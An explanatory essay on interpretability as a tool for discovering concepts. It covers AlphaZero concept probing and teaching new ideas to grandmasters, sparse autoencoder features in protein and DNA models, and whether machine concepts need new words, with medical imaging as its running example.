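An endoscopist can test whether a network relies on polyps because she knows what a polyp looks like. If the network relies on a sign of disease that no doctor has described, she can't collect example images of it or describe it in a text prompt. A discovery method might still show her the pattern, such as a faint mottling of the tissue that raises the score for "abnormal". But she couldn't tell whether the mottling is an early stage of inflammation or an artifact of how one hospital compresses its images, because either would be unfamiliar to her and either could predict the label in that hospital's data. The medical knowledge that let her dismiss the insertion tube as a shortcut is little help here.

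A discovered pattern is therefore only a hypothesis. To confirm it as a sign of disease, researchers must show that it also predicts the disease in patients from other hospitals and agrees with an independent measurement, such as a biopsy. Whether doctors can learn to see it is a separate question. Researchers have attempted the whole process, from extracting a concept to teaching it, in chess, where the rules are fixed, strong programs can check a move, and the data contain no scanner artifacts.

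### Finding known concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without training on human games. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the game's result. A search then uses these outputs to explore possible continuations and choose a move.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, first looked for concepts that people already have. They reasoned that if AlphaZero's activations bore no relation to human concepts, a deeper search would probably not be worthwhile. They took definitions from Stockfish, a conventional chess program, and added 116 of their own, such as whether a player has both bishops. A program can calculate these concepts for any position, so nobody had to label examples. The researchers then used regression on about 100,000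 positions to predict each concept's value from the activations of one layer, and repeated this for every layer and many stages of training.

Early in training, most concepts were hard to predict from the activations. After about 32,000 of the million training steps, many became much easier to predict. The researchers also predicted AlphaZero's evaluation of a position from the difference between the two sides' piece counts. The weights for the pieces approached the values chess players commonly use. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the paper, compared games between successive versions of AlphaZero before seeing the other results. He too concluded that AlphaZero learned the value of pieces first and king safety later.

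Regression shows that the activations contain information about a concept, but not that the network uses it. Most of the patterns that matrix factorisation found in the later layers remained unexplained, and they might include concepts that people don't have.

The study also gives a reason to be careful about learning from a single network. Many players consider two replies equally good in one position of a well-known opening. AlphaZero gave one of these replies a probability of 5.5%, 92.8%, 88.9% and 7.7% in four training runs that differed in their random starting point. A player who studied only the second network might have concluded that this reply was better, when the network's preference for it was due to chance in training.

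### Extracting concepts that human games lack

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for new concepts in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025; preprint 2023). They began with positions from AlphaZero's games where two late versions of the network chose different moves. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher on the Elo scale, the usual measure of playing strength, so it should score about 61% against the other. The disagreements pointed to knowledge that AlphaZero had acquired late in training.

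For each position, the researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search selected with worse lines that it had considered. They looked for a vector v that separates the two:

$$\min_v \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v\cdot z_t^{+} \ge v\cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every } t\le T$$

Here z⁺ is the activation after t moves of the selected line, z⁻ is the activation at the same point in a worse line, and T is the length of the lines. The objective minimises the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, which favours vectors with few non-zero entries. A vector of zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so a useful solution also needs a minimum gap between the two sides.

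Suppose the layer has two neurons, and the activations are (3, 1) and (4, 2) in the selected line and (1, 2) and (2, 2) in the worse one. With a minimum gap of 1, the solution is v = (0.5, 0). The second neuron gets zero weight because the first alone separates the lines. Schut and colleagues added worse lines that branch off at later moves, which makes v less likely to capture an accidental difference. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality.

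To decide which layers to search, the researchers passed 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games through the network. In one late layer, the activations varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's positions and 7,857 for the human positions. This suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something human games lack, though the extra directions need not correspond to useful ideas.

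The next test, whether another network could learn from the vectors, eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. For each vector, the researchers collected prototypes, positions in which that vector separates the selected line from a worse one. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of these positions, trained it on some of them, and measured how often the two versions agreed on the rest. For comparison, they trained the earlier version on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less.

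The last filter was novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each vector from the k main directions of the human games and, separately, from those of AlphaZero's games:

$$\text{novelty} = \min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{\text{human}}\Big\rVert^2-\min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{\text{AZ}}\Big\rVert^2$$

If the error is 0.5 with the human directions and 0.3 with AlphaZero's, the novelty is 0.2. The researchers kept a vector only if its novelty was positive for every k they tried. This filter removed another 27.1%. Of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters.

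The novelty score compares games, so it would count an idea as new if grandmasters knew it but rarely got to play it. This could happen, for example, if their opponents avoid the positions in which the idea works.

### Four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. Each worked on three or four concepts, and no two players had the same set. They first solved about four puzzles per concept without help, then saw AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and last phases at random and never told the players which concept a puzzle illustrated.

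| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players solved 25% of the puzzles before seeing the solutions and 47% afterwards. The number solved rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The fourth player's result may contain a misprint, because the paper reports a gain of 6 percentage points, which fits 7 of 16 but not 7 of 15.

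The paper reports a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error seems too small. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts and fell for two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. Because scores change by whole puzzles, the standard error must be at least 0.32 if each concept counts as one observation. The average gain would then be at most 2.7 times its standard error instead of seven times. The gain could still be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the reported standard error suggests.

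Schut and colleagues do not describe a human control group, so the grandmasters may have improved because AlphaZero's solutions prompted them to look for surprising moves in general, not because they had learned particular concepts. The researchers acknowledge this but argue that players at this level already look for such moves. They could have tested this with a second group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions and then took the same final test. The researchers made this comparison for the earlier version of the network, so there is stronger evidence that the network learned the concepts than that the grandmasters did.

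A solution also counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The study therefore shows that the players agreed with AlphaZero more often, but it didn't measure whether they won more games. Agreeing more often is probably an improvement, since AlphaZero is much stronger than the players.

One puzzle shows what a grandmaster could learn from AlphaZero. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked a pawn move by Black, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened the protection of Black's king, which later allowed White to give up the queen, conventionally worth 9 points, for a knight and a bishop worth 6. The sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on its original square.

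For this concept, the player solved 0 of 4 puzzles at first and 2 of 4 afterwards. A second puzzle for the same concept involves a slow regrouping of pieces and an unusual pawn sacrifice, and the researchers admit that it isn't clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common. The player may have learned a new concept or a few useful tricks, and four puzzles are too few to tell which.

### Hypotheses in medicine

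A medical hypothesis needs more outside evidence than an idea in chess, because a doctor can't test a visual sign the way chess players can test an idea, by continuing the game.

A generator can at least make an unnamed pattern visible. The causal framework of Bjøru and colleagues used one to add a named concept to an image, but a generator can also change an image until the classifier's score for "abnormal" rises. Doctors then compare the two versions and describe the difference. They would recognise an added insertion tube as a shortcut and an added polyp as an established sign. If the blood vessels become paler and no one knows why that should matter, they have a hypothesis.

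The doctors' agreement would confirm only that the vessels look paler. The generator may also have changed the colour of the whole image, and the classifier may have responded to that. Developers could check by changing only the vessels. Then someone would have to look for pale vessels in real patients whose diagnosis doesn't depend on the network. Suppose biopsies show that 200 of 500 patients at a new hospital have the disease, and pale vessels appear in 60 of these 200 (30%) and in 30 of the other 300 (10%). The association would then be real at that hospital, but its cause would still be unknown, because pale vessels might result from a drug that many of the sick patients take.

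### Features of biological models

Biologists can run a more direct test, because they can alter a protein and measure what happens. Protein language models are networks trained on sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) cites InterPLM, which used sparse autoencoders to find thousands of features in these models that correspond to binding sites, structural motifs and functional domains. *Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models* (2025) reports that features in Evo 2, a model of DNA, correlated with known elements of genes such as exons and introns.

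These matches suggest that the features have biological meaning, but biologists already knew about the binding sites and exons. *Position* (2025) argues for using sparse autoencoders to discover unknowns, and for that purpose the features without a match are more interesting.

*RumiFold* (2026) compared features with the annotations of 100,000 proteins in Swiss-Prot, a database of known proteins. A feature received a label only if it predicted an annotation on new proteins better than an untrained set of features of the same size did. In one model, 13.7% of the features received a label, compared with 1.1% in the untrained set. Most labelled features detect a protein family or a domain, which is a distinct part that many proteins share.

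Some of the other 86.3% may be noise or mixtures of known properties. Others may describe something real that Swiss-Prot doesn't record, since the researchers counted every missing annotation as evidence against a label. If a feature responds to known binding sites in 90 proteins and to a similar stretch in ten proteins with no annotated site, it predicts ten new binding sites. A laboratory could change the amino acids in these stretches and measure whether the proteins still bind the same molecule. If binding stopped, that would be good evidence for the sites, independent of the model.

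Researchers can also change a feature inside the model. *Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models* describes how Parsan and colleagues increased a feature related to how strongly amino acids repel water, then passed the altered activations to a program that predicts protein structure. Such an experiment can show that the feature affects the predicted structure, but laboratory work is needed to determine whether a real protein would fold that way. The RumiFold researchers edited their model's activations only along directions they had chosen. They had not added or removed any of the autoencoder's features, and they call their labels descriptions, not causal tests.

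### Do new concepts need new words?

Schut's team taught with puzzles partly to avoid putting the concepts into words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people will need new words for machine concepts. They start from the premise that human and machine concepts differ, even where a familiar word seems to fit both. Their example is a neuron in a language model whose activation tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Researchers named it the "sentiment neuron", which suggests that it matches what people mean by sentiment. A new word would remind them that the two probably differ in ways they have yet to discover.

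A good word also leaves out most of the detail but is still specific enough to be useful. People can't understand a complete list of a network's weights, and they can't predict AlphaZero's moves just from knowing that it readily gives up pieces for a better position. People can also combine a new word with the words they already have.

Hewitt and colleagues consider the objection that existing words are enough, since people often extend their knowledge by combining familiar terms into longer descriptions. They concede that this may be possible for any concept, but reply that long descriptions hinder communication. Their example is having to describe a house each time because the word "house" didn't exist. This is a good argument that new words are useful, but it doesn't support the claim in the paper's title that people can't understand AI without them.

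Their experiments don't answer this question either. They add new words to a language model by training only the numbers that represent those words. Two of the words stand for the length and diversity of responses, which people could already describe. A third stands for the model's own notion of a good response, which is closer to what an expert would need, but it concerns text quality rather than a sign in an image or a plan in chess.

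The grandmasters apparently learned something without having a word for it. A shared word might have helped them compare what they had learned and notice if they had understood the concept differently. A neutral label such as "pattern 12" would be safer for the mottling in the endoscopy images than a medical name, which could make the mottling sound like an established sign before any biopsy has confirmed it.
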